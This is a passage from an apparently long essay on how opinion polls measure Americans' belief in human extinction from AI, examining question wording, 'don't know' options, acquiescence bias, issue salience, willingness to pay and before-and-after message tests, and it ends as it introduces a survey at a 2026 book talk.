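| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | Future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very, somewhat, not so, or not at all concerned | US adults | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | Risk that AI destroys humanity | Almost certain, significant, moderate, very small, none | 2,064 US adults, online | 17% almost certain; 63% at least moderate |
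| Politico, same dates | Same | Same | Over 2,000 people in each of six countries | 12% almost certain on average; 55–65% at least moderate, depending on the country |
| YouGov, 2026 | AI causing the end of humanity | Level of concern | US opt-in panel | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years | Very positive to very negative | 1,320 US adults, probability panel | 39% negative; no extinction question |
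| YouGov for Yahoo, 23–27 October 2025 | "AI will destroy humanity", "at some point in the future" | Very, somewhat, not very, or not at all likely | 1,770 US adults, opt-in panel | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| MarketingProfs on YouGov, November–December 2024 | AI causing the end of the human race | Level of concern | 1,110 US adults, opt-in panel | 36% concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June 2023 | Reducing extinction risk from AI "should be a global priority" | Agree to disagree, with a neutral option | 2,407 US adults, online | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
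| Rethink Priorities, same poll | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Any percentage | Same | Median 15% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | AI ending the human race | Level of concern; likelihood | 1,000 US adult citizens, opt-in panel | 46% concerned; 44% at least somewhat likely |

Ruth, the school office manager who puts the chance at one in twenty, could be counted on both sides of this table. She is a bit worried, so Quinnipiac would include her in its 73 percent. On Yahoo's question she would tick "not very likely", which would put her in the 47 percent who think AI won't destroy humanity. On Politico's question she could call one in twenty either a "moderate" or a "very small" risk.

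### "Could", "will" and where to draw the line

People who take the question of whether AI *could* cause extinction literally can say yes even if they think the chance is tiny. In April 2023, only 10 percent of YouGov's respondents called it impossible for AI to end the human race. Two months later, Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage and estimated that 13 percent of Americans would answer exactly zero. So nearly nine in ten Americans might say yes to the literal question, even though many of them thought the chance was about 1 percent.

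Quinnipiac's phrase contains two hedges, "could" and "potentially", and something can threaten human survival without ending it. This wording probably helps explain why its figure is 20 points above Yahoo's. But Quinnipiac also asked about concern rather than likelihood, and asked eleven months later, so we can't tell from the gap how much "could" contributes.

A graded scale avoids the could-or-will problem, but creates a choice about where to draw the line. The Russian news site 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* gives the two American answers that The Blaze leaves out: 15 percent saw a very small risk and 7 percent saw none. Adding up from the top, the same answers support four different headlines:

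- 17 percent think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity
- 37 percent see at least a significant risk
- 63 percent see at least a moderate risk
- 78 percent see at least a very small risk

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) uses the third cutoff, adding that about two-thirds of respondents "warn of moderate risk". Only 26 percent chose "moderate", and the rest of the two-thirds chose a higher level of risk. The political divide also depends on the cutoff. Among Americans who voted in 2024, 17 percent on each side said "almost certainly", but the share choosing "moderate" or above was 11 points higher on the left than on the right.

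72news.ru seems to have reported the answers to one of this poll's questions as answers to another, which is a worse error than rounding. It says that 50.8 percent of Britons and 47.7 percent of Americans see such risks. But *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* gives 50.8 percent as the highest share of people in any of the six countries who want to pause AI development, and The Blaze gives 48 percent as the share of Americans who want a pause.

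Words like "likely" also mean different things to different people. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities gave people a verbal scale and estimated that 66 percent of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June it asked for a number instead, and the median was 15 percent. If the questions were otherwise alike and opinion changed little between the surveys, the median American would call extinction from AI "not at all likely" and also give it a 15 percent chance. There have also been disputes over the wording of polls of AI researchers.

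### Being worried and thinking it likely

In April 2023, 46 percent of respondents were concerned about extinction from AI and almost the same share, 44 percent, thought it likely. The two shares differed more for other threats. Among the same respondents, 62 percent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about it. People can accept that something may happen but see no use in worrying about it, and others, like Ruth, worry about things they think improbable.

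Asking about concern instead of likelihood also changes who seems to believe the warning. In the same poll, 62 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about human extinction from any cause, compared with 29 percent of those aged 65 and over. When YouGov asked how likely extinction was within a decade, the figures were 30 and 13 percent, so the gap fell from 33 points to 17. Treating concern as belief would overstate how much the generations disagree.

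### By when?

Yahoo's respondents judged whether AI would destroy humanity "at some point in the future", which sets no time limit. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 18 percent thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause, and 51 percent thought so for the next thousand years. A poll that measures openness to the warning that companies may kill everyone soon needs to ask about the near future. Rethink Priorities' deadline of 2100 is better, though a respondent aged 70 may still think of extinction by then as something that would happen after their own death.

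### AI alone or on a list

In early April 2023, YouGov asked about AI as a cause of extinction without listing other causes, after questions about superhuman AI and a proposed pause. Critics on social media said these earlier questions might have primed people, so YouGov ran a second poll that moved the pause question to the end, dropped the one about superhuman AI, and listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction. In both polls, 46 percent were concerned. The second poll had 1,000 respondents, so it could have missed an effect of two or three points, but probably not a large one.

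The list gave a sense of scale that the single question lacked. AI came fifth of the nine for concern, at 46 percent, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 percent each), a pandemic (53) and climate change (52). An alien invasion came last, with 25 percent concerned about it and 25 percent thinking it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The alien result is a reason to give less weight to any figure in the twenties, but subtracting 25 from AI's 46 would not isolate the sincere answers, since some people may really expect an alien invasion.

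Naming a cause seems to raise concern by itself. Fewer respondents were concerned about the end of the human race in general (43 percent) than about AI causing it, even though the general question includes extinction caused by AI. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific scenario more probable than a general one that includes it.

Asking people to *choose* from a list makes the threats compete. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents could pick up to three likely causes of extinction, and 26 percent picked a pandemic. That was about half the share who had been concerned about one in 2023. The two years between the surveys may explain some of the drop, but the limit also matters, because people who are worried about five threats have to leave two out. Such a list ranks the threats but doesn't measure how many people believe in each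 one.

### Room to say "don't know"

Yahoo's question had no "not sure" option, so the 53 percent who called the destruction of humanity likely and the 47 percent who called it unlikely add up to 100 percent. The previous question, which asked the same people whether AI's effect on humanity would be positive or negative, did have that option, and 13 percent chose it. In Politico's American sample, the five answers add up to 85 percent, so about 15 percent presumably didn't know.

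If 15 percent of Yahoo's respondents had also chosen a "not sure" option, drawn proportionally from both sides, the 53 percent majority would have fallen to 45 percent. This is only an illustration, since nobody asked the question both with and without that option.

Two small "no answer" figures from web surveys can mean different things, so a reader has to check whether each questionnaire offered "not sure" as an option. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), "no answer" includes web respondents who skip a question and telephone respondents who say they don't know. If a question offers "not sure", "no answer" covers only skips and refusals.

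If a question offers "don't know" as an answer, some people with a vague leaning will choose it to save effort. A pollster can limit the distortion by reporting the result both as a share of everyone asked and as a share of those who gave a view.

### Agreeing with whatever comes up

The standard demonstration of acquiescence is an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They asked a random half of their respondents whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60 percent agreed. They asked the other half about the reverse statement, and about 57 percent agreed. Since the halves differed only by chance, at least 17 percent of people would apparently have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

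The same design gives a rough correction. If a share A agrees with a statement and a share B agrees with its opposite, and the habit of agreeing inflates both equally, then the share who really hold the first view is about

(A + (1 − B)) / 2

For the crime question, that is (0.60 + 0.43) / 2, or roughly 52 percent. A pollster could do this for AI by giving half the sample the statement "AI will cause human extinction" and the other half "AI will not cause human extinction".

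AI polls show signs of the same habit. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones. Both can be true, so this isn't proof. Yahoo's poll is stronger evidence. A majority of its respondents called each of five predictions about AI likely. Sixty-one percent called it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent called it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. These figures add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of respondents called both likely.

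In the same poll, 53 percent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, but only 47 percent expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative. So at least 6 percent of respondents called our destruction likely without calling AI's effect mostly negative. They may all have answered "not sure" about the effect, which doesn't strictly contradict their other answer but is odd for people who think AI will probably destroy humanity. Some may have clicked through a grid of questions without considering each one.

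### What 59 percent agreed to

Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll shows that a single agreement question can leave a lot unmeasured, even when the pollster is careful. The team recruited people through the online platform Prolific, then used a statistical model to estimate how each type of American would answer and weighted the types to match the population. It asked about agreement and support in random order, and found that 59 percent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and 58 percent supported it, so the result doesn't depend on the word "agree".

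The statement itself is the problem because it combines several claims: that AI poses some risk of extinction, that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and that it belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone can accept the first and reject the last. Half of Americans put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 15 percent or less, and 59 percent agreed with the statement, so at least 9 percent did both, and probably many more.

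To find out what the people who disagreed had in mind, the same organisation asked a new sample to explain their answers, in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. This time 31.2 percent disagreed, and the researchers sorted their comments by theme:

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
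| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Of the 31.2 percent who disagreed, only 23.4 percent said that AI wouldn't cause extinction, or about 7 percent of the whole sample. More may have thought so without writing it down, but the usual reading, that 26 or 31 percent "reject the risk", is clearly wrong. Many objected to the comparison. One wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad", and others thought climate change would cause extinction first. Younger people were more likely than older ones to say that other priorities mattered more (43.3 against 27.8 percent).

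Some of the "not yet" group may be open to the warning. One respondent concluded that we aren't close because Siri couldn't take dictation reliably. Another had written a paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity, and it still hadn't happened. These are judgements about timing, and AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so they might answer differently now.

The researchers didn't code the comments of the 59 percent who agreed, because many simply repeated that AI was risky. Their reasons for agreeing are therefore unclear. Some may fear extinction, and others may just think that reducing risks sounds sensible.

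### Opinions formed on the spot

George Bishop showed that people will give opinions on something that doesn't exist by asking them about a Public Affairs Act he had invented. The political scientist Philip Converse had earlier found a related problem in interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers on some issues changed so much, and with so little pattern, that he concluded many of them had no real opinion.

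Later work on invented issues found that people answer the question they think the pollster means, so the earlier experiments don't mean that answers about extinction are random. A respondent who has never considered extinction may take "Will AI destroy humanity?" as "Do you like where AI is going?" In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and the 53 percent in the Yahoo poll may partly measure the same mood. That figure is still useful to a campaigner, but it can't support a claim that half the country has considered extinction and thinks it likely.

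Annenberg's panel allows a version of Converse's test, since 1,241 people answered in both waves. Their answers about AI's impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is perfect consistency. If everyone with a view gave the same answer both times, and everyone else picked at random from the same spread of answers, the correlation would equal the share of people with a view, and the other 36 percent would be guessing. That figure is only a rough guide, because real changes of mind also lower the correlation, while a habit of always choosing the middle raises it. For comparison, a question about people's own behaviour, how often they used AI, had a correlation of 0.66.

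Most people seem to have a fairly stable general attitude to AI. A pollster could test whether they also have a stable attitude to extinction from AI by asking the same people the same question a few months apart. The pollster could also include an invented AI danger in a list of real ones. If 20 percent said they were very concerned about the invented danger, that would be a reason to discount the figures for the real ones.

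### Reading a trend

The polls asked different questions, so comparing their results doesn't show a trend in belief. Belief would appear to collapse if we compared Yahoo's 53 percent in October 2025 with the 27 percent of registered voters who called extinction from AI likely in June 2026, in a poll reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Comparing YouGov's 36 percent from late 2024 with Quinnipiac's 73 percent would instead suggest a surge.

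Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare. YouGov's concern question is the best available series on extinction. The share of people concerned fell from 46 percent in April 2023 to 36 percent in late 2024, a drop well outside the margin of error, and YouGov reported another rise during 2025. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent, a difference that an overall average would have hidden.

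Events can matter more than wording. In April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause on some AI development, YouGov asked about such a pause and 69 percent were in favour. In its second poll that month, it randomly assigned people to three versions of the question. Support was 61 percent with the original wording, 57 percent without any arguments, and 60 percent with arguments from both sides. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But with about 330 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 7.5 points, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of ten. Random assignment is still the right way to test wording, with a larger sample.

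Asking the same people the same question again makes changes easier to detect. Between Annenberg's two waves, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by 11.8 points, with a 95% interval from 6.9 to 16.6. The estimate based only on changes in individuals' answers is 12.5 points, with a narrower interval from 9.0 to 16.1. The share expecting AI to harm the country didn't change detectably. The second wave ended on 19 July, too early to show much effect from the summer's hacking news.

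### Rewriting a weak question

Here is a question that a campaign might commission:

> Do you agree or disagree that AI could destroy humanity?

It would probably get a large majority, and nobody would know what the majority meant. A better version is:

> Some people think AI will cause the death of all or nearly all humans by 2100. Others think it won't. What do you think?
>
> - It almost certainly will
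> - It probably will
> - The chances are about even
> - It probably won't
> - It almost certainly won't
> - I haven't thought about this enough to say

The new version says "the death of all or nearly all humans" because "destroy humanity" might also mean ruining civilisation or making people stupid. It uses "will" and a graded scale because almost anyone can agree that something *could* happen. It gives a date so that people don't answer about the distant future, and it mentions both views so that the wording doesn't push them towards agreeing. A random half of respondents should see the views and the first five answers in reverse order, in case people favour whatever comes first.

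The last option is included because a similar one eliminated most of the made-up opinions in Bishop's experiment. The pollster should ask this question before any others about AI, so that earlier questions don't influence the answers, and publish all six percentages so that readers can decide for themselves which answers count as belief.

Ruth would answer "it probably won't", which is correct but misses her openness. So the question needs a companion:

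> Whatever you think the chances are, which is closer to your view?
>
> - This is a possibility we should take seriously
> - This is not a possibility we should take seriously
> - I'm not sure

YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) similarly asked people in Britain whether this was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". That wording is balanced and short, but "realistic" could mean either likely or merely possible.

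Before using the new questions, the pollster should read them to ten or so people and ask each to explain them in their own words. If half of them talk about job losses, the wording needs more work. An organisation that already has years of results from an older question should keep using it alongside the new one for at least one wave, randomly assigning each respondent to one of the two. It can then see how much of any jump in the results comes from the change of wording.

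## Finding out whether the belief matters to those who hold it

People can expect a disaster and still give it little thought when they vote. The online magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain, its director of political data, reports that 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues.

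Subtracting 25 from 27 leaves about 2 percent who did both, and the rest of the table follows from the totals:

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Didn't call it likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone were barely more likely than other voters to treat it as a major issue. About 7 percent of them ranked AI highly (2 out of 27), compared with between 5 and 6 percent of everyone else (4 out of 73). If the belief had nothing to do with the ranking, we would expect 1.6 percent of all voters to hold the belief and rank AI highly, which is close to the actual 2 percent.

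Rounding makes this less certain, because the true overlap could be from 1 to 3 percent. At 1 percent, believers would be about half as likely as other voters to rank AI highly, and at 3 percent they would be nearly three times as likely. Even then, almost nine in ten believers would have left AI out of their top two. A pollster reporting such a small overlap should publish the number of people in it, which here is about 60.

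In the first column, about two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly didn't call extinction likely, a result the headline left out. They may have been thinking about jobs or data centres, or may just like the technology. A campaigner looking for voters who already care about AI would mostly meet people who care about it for reasons other than extinction.

The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong, because a voter who ranks AI third, behind the cost of living and healthcare, counts as not caring. The poll also doesn't measure openness.

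### Asking without a list

Days after *The Argument*'s poll, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to say in a few words what they thought was the most important political issue. The economy came first with 32 percent, followed by politics (12 percent) and Iran (10 percent). AI wasn't a category, so anyone who named it must have been counted in the 6 percent under "other" or in a different category. For example, a coder might file "AI taking our jobs" under the economy.

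This question is the strictest test of salience, because respondents have to think of AI without help and then put it ahead of everything else. It shows when an issue has become a leading concern, but it can't distinguish between issues that haven't. Mentions of AI could rise from 0.2 to 2 percent of answers and still be reported under "other". Pollsters who repeat the question every week also have a reason to keep the same categories, so a new issue may grow for months before it gets its own category. Counting every mention of AI separately, whichever category the answer ends up in, would solve this problem.

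Surveys can also ask an open question about extinction itself. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make such risks better known, asked American and Dutch respondents for the three likeliest causes of human extinction by 2100. Rethink Priorities reports that about 7 percent of the Americans and 11 percent of the Dutch included AI. It put a similar question to 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024, and 9 percent named AI, far behind climate change (58 percent), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42 percent) and pandemics (37 percent).

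In 2023, YouGov let people in Britain pick up to three causes from a list, and 17 percent picked AI. Without a list, only 9 percent named it, though several other causes did better. Climate change rose from 38 to 58 percent and pandemics from 29 to 37, probably because most people filled in all three blanks, while those given a list ticked only about two boxes. AI should have gained from this too, which makes its drop more informative. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but worry about looking silly.

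These open questions measure whether AI comes to mind as a way for humanity to end, but it can come to mind without mattering to the respondent. Someone who writes "robots" in the third blank may never think about them again. Later polls show much higher figures, such as the 27 percent in *The Argument*'s poll and the 33 percent who saw a "high risk" of extinction in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. But both polls mentioned extinction from AI to respondents, so they can't show whether more people now think of it unaided. Finding out would require asking the open question again.

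### Choosing from a list or rating one issue at a time

In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters chose the biggest issue facing the country from 16 options in random order, then the second biggest from the remaining 15. This is a sensible way to use a list. A longer list can show movement among minor issues. In a 2026 poll reported by Gizmodo, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other.

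AI ranks low outside the United States too. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the public considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and several others. They describe this both as AI's place on a list and as the view of "unprompted" members of the public, but rating listed problems is a different test from naming problems unprompted. If respondents did see a list, the result is worse for campaigners, because people ranked AI low even after being reminded of it.

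*On the Razor's Edge* (2025), Seismic Foundation's press release about the same survey, announces that the public is ready to mobilise. The foundation had sorted respondents into 20 groups and picked out five that were willing to take civic action and were either concerned about AI or had jobs exposed to it. A survey on almost any subject would contain a few groups like that. They can help a campaigner decide whom to approach first, but they can't show that the public as a whole is ready.

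A better reason not to read too much into AI's low rank is that concern about AI can be recorded under another issue. In the five countries, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships, and Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI as one of several forces making life less secure. Someone who picks "unemployment" because they expect software to replace them has in a sense ranked AI highly, but their answer doesn't show it. Asking "What made you choose that?" would reveal the reason. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) describes one way to collect such answers online. Its 1,087 adult respondents spoke into a microphone, and the researchers transcribed and categorised what they said.

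The US midterm elections of November 2026 showed how much question format matters. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet exit polls found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters (CBS News, 2026, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*).

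Cygnal's question seems to have made voters choose among issues, whereas CBS let them call any number of issues a major factor. About nine in ten said this of government corruption, and about as many said it of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). "Over half" is modest by comparison. But a question that allows only one answer has the opposite fault, because one or two big issues can take up most of the answers. In an Associated Press election poll, about 4 in 10 voters chose the economy as the most important issue and 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left roughly 3 in 10 for everything else. It makes sense to ask both kinds of question and to publish the rating for AI next to the ratings for other issues.

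Asking about the future can also change the ranking. The British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media (2026)). The countries and wording differ from those in *The Argument*'s poll, so the gap between a third and 6 percent can't be attributed entirely to the time frame. Still, a poll that asks only about today's issues may miss people who expect AI to matter soon.

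### Worry in daily life

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. From 2,444 responses, Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimated that 72 percent of adults worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10 percent worried a lot or more. Yet 51 percent supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25 percent opposed one, so many people supported a pause without worrying much about AI in their daily lives.

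They asked about daily worry because people who tell YouGov they are "concerned" might mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious. The new question measures only anxiety, but it covers all of AI's negative effects, not just extinction. Worry was less strongly associated with expecting extinction than with expecting AI to do more harm than good.

Elsey and Moss also point out that they had no figures on worry about other issues. If 72 percent of Americans worried little about nuclear war from day to day, the result for AI would be unremarkable. A better survey would ask the same question about five or six issues in random order. Because some people worry about everything, it would then compare each person's worry about AI with their own average for the other issues.

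Later polls have asked about pausing or slowing AI more often than about daily worry. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 48 percent of Americans wanted a pause. Support seems about the same as in 2023, though the polls' different wording makes the comparison uncertain. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. None of these polls shows whether people think about the subject unprompted.

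### What people would give up

Supporting a safety measure means little if the respondent gives up nothing for it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent of Americans backed independent safety standards for AI companies, but the companies, not the respondents, would have to meet them. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said so of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China. These answers allow some comparison of priorities, but respondents could call every goal important without choosing among them.

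A trade-off question makes respondents choose, but it works only if they value what they would lose. In Buchanan's focus groups, explaining that data centres help to run satellite navigation and Netflix did little to persuade some participants, who replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more data centres were needed. Slower AI development would be no sacrifice for them, so asking whether they would accept it would overstate their commitment.

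The cost also has to be specific. In *The Argument*'s poll, voters said they would support a universal basic income if AI caused widespread problems. The magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that this depends on whether they imagine $15,000 a year or $50,000. A question about AI could instead read:

> Would you support or oppose an international ban on building superintelligence if it raised your household's costs by $20 a month?

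A random third of respondents would see a cost of $5, a third $20 and a third $80. Suppose, using invented figures, that support among people who expect extinction falls from 70 percent at $5 to 60 percent at $80, while among other voters it falls from 60 to 25. That would suggest the belief matters a great deal to those who hold it, whatever they had said about their top two issues. If support fell equally fast in both groups, the belief would seem to matter little. People spend imaginary money more freely than real money, so a stricter version would give each respondent a real $5 bonus and let them keep it or donate some of it to a charity working on AI risk, a food bank or a medical charity.

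Trade-offs also pick up people like Ruth, the school office manager, who would back a costly ban but never names AI as a problem.

### Why someone might expect extinction and rank it low

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Jain compares this to the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the US ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown beforehand that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans.

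The comparison works for job losses but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to punish the party responsible. Only a smaller disaster or a near miss could lead to that punishment. The hacking incidents of July 2026 were a partial test, and AI still came last in Cygnal's poll four months later. "Theoretical" could also describe several states of mind, which have different consequences for campaigners.

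**The belief may not be sincere.** Many of the answers may be non-attitudes, given by people with no real opinion, which would explain why belief and ranking were almost unrelated in *The Argument*'s poll. But the 2023 survey suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because people who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely were also more supportive of a pause. Random answers wouldn't produce that pattern, though a general dislike of AI could produce some of it.

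**Extinction may seem far off.** In 2023, 22 percent of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, but only 9 percent thought so for the next ten. If the same proportion applied to the 27 percent in *The Argument*'s poll, about 11 percent of voters would expect extinction within a decade. That is still several times the 2 percent who both expected it and ranked AI highly. Distance in time therefore probably explains part of the gap between the 27 percent and the 2 percent, but not most of it.

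**People may think nothing can be done.** Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times article, brought up *The Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Elsey and Moss similarly suggest that people worry more about losing a job because they feel they could do something about it. Yet ordinary voters can't do much about a war either, and 10 percent of Napolitan poll respondents named Iran as the top issue. People's concern may depend instead on whether they think the *government* could do something.

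**Voters may believe the warnings but have had no way to act on them.** Few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, according to the Los Angeles Times, so a voter who fears extinction has no obvious party to vote for. When people could vote on data centres in November 2026, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests, even though AI came last among the things that drove people's votes. Mills counts 27 successful measures against data centres and 13 defeats for proposals that would have helped them.

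But those voters probably weren't expressing a hidden fear of extinction. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed data centres in their communities. When asked for reasons, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills, while 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. The ballots show that an issue can rank low nationally and still win votes when the question is concrete and local. It is unknown whether this would work for a ban on superintelligence, which has no local site to object to.

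A pollster could distinguish between these explanations by asking more of the voters who call extinction likely:

| Explanation | Extra question | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real view | Before today, had you ever thought about whether AI could cause human extinction? | Most say no, and many give a different answer about extinction a month later |
| Too far off | When do you think it would most likely happen? | Most give a distant date, and those who give a near one rank AI much higher |
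| Nothing can be done | Could governments do anything to make it much less likely? | Most say no, and those who say yes rank AI much higher |
| No way to act | Which of these two candidates would you vote for? | A candidate's promise to ban superintelligence sways them far more than it sways other voters |

Measuring the last row requires an experiment, because almost anyone will say that a candidate's position on extinction would matter to them. Each respondent sees several pairs of invented candidates, whose party and positions on prices, healthcare and AI vary at random, and picks one from each pair. The pollster then calculates how much promising a ban raises a candidate's chance of being chosen, and compares that with the effect of promising to cut grocery prices. This compares AI with other issues even among respondents who would not have thought of it unprompted.

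More than one explanation could apply to the same person, so every believer should get all four questions. *The Argument*'s sample included about 750 people who expected extinction but didn't rank AI highly, which is enough to estimate within about 4 percentage points how they would split on a yes-or-no question. The questions about top issues should come at the start of the survey, before any mention of AI.

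## Testing what a message does to those who hear it

Polls on extinction from AI mostly record what people think before anyone has tried to persuade them. Campaigners also need to know whether people who hear the warning take it more seriously, stay indifferent or reject it. That means comparing what people think after a message with what they would have thought without it. Researchers can't observe what the same people would have thought, so they have to estimate it, and some ways of doing so are much worse than others.

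### Asking people whether they changed

The simplest way to estimate a message's effect is to ask people to compare their views now with what they remember thinking before. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about AI risk. One described experts' worries, another explained how AI systems can take goals too literally, a third used an analogy to explain superintelligence, and the last told a story of humans gradually losing control. After reading for about three minutes, people reported how the text had affected them. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21 percent who were "much more concerned", and about 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

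Twenty of the 100 were Wilson's friends and family, whom he thanks for putting up with months of talk about AI risk. Even strangers would struggle to say accurately how a text changed their concern. They must remember how concerned they were before reading it, and the question implies that their concern should have changed. Ruth might politely tick "a bit more concerned" even if she still puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty.

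Wilson concludes that the texts had a moderate effect, but the measure he relies on, Cohen's f, describes how much the four texts differed *from each other*. It can be calculated from the F statistic, which compares the spread between the groups' averages with the spread within groups. F is about 1, on average, when all the texts work equally well. With four texts and 100 readers,

f = √(F × 3/96)

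so four equally good texts would typically give an f of about 0.18. Wilson's figures were 0.23 for concern and 0.18 for regulation. The story about gradual loss of control did best on both questions, but another 100 readers could easily have preferred a different text.

Random assignment was a good idea, but the study had too few readers to show which text worked best. Even with more readers, it couldn't have shown whether any of the texts worked, because there was no control group that read about something else.

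### Asking the same question twice

A *before-and-after design* records people's views before and after they see a message, so it doesn't rely on their memory of what they used to think. In ten surveys of 50 people each, the Existential Risk Observatory asked American and Dutch adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century, showed them a news article or video about the danger, and asked again. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and it rose 4.8 points more after videos than after articles.

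The study also asked people to rank the events most likely to cause human extinction. It counted a success whenever someone moved AI up their list or added it. On average, 40 percent of people did so, ranging from 26 to 64 percent depending on the item. This score ignores people who moved AI down. If 100 people answered twice without seeing any message in between, and 20 moved AI up, 20 moved it down and 60 left it alone, the success rate would still be 20 percent.

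The rise of 6.8 points doesn't have that flaw, because falls count against it. But being asked about extinction from AI can make the idea seem more plausible, and by the second question most people will have guessed what the study is about. A comparison group deals with both problems. Its members answer the same questions at the same times, with an unrelated video in between, and the researcher subtracts their change:

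effect = (after − before, with the message) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose a comparison group had watched a film about deep-sea fish and gone from 13.5 to 17 percent. The warning would then have added only 3.3 points. Researchers should assign the films at random, because people who chose to watch the warning would probably differ from the others to begin with.

It's also hard to say why some items did better than others. One reader of the study's summary thought a CNN clip had done well because it featured Stephen Hawking, and another credited a different speaker's smooth delivery. To test these explanations, researchers would need to have different speakers deliver the same words.

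### An hour with Nate Soares

The survey at Soares's Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 used the same design but had a far less typical audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Soares and Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who moderated, describe a 13-minute talk, about 35 minutes of conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of audience questions. Of about 180 attendees, 129 filled in the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the two sets of answers could be matched for 89 people.

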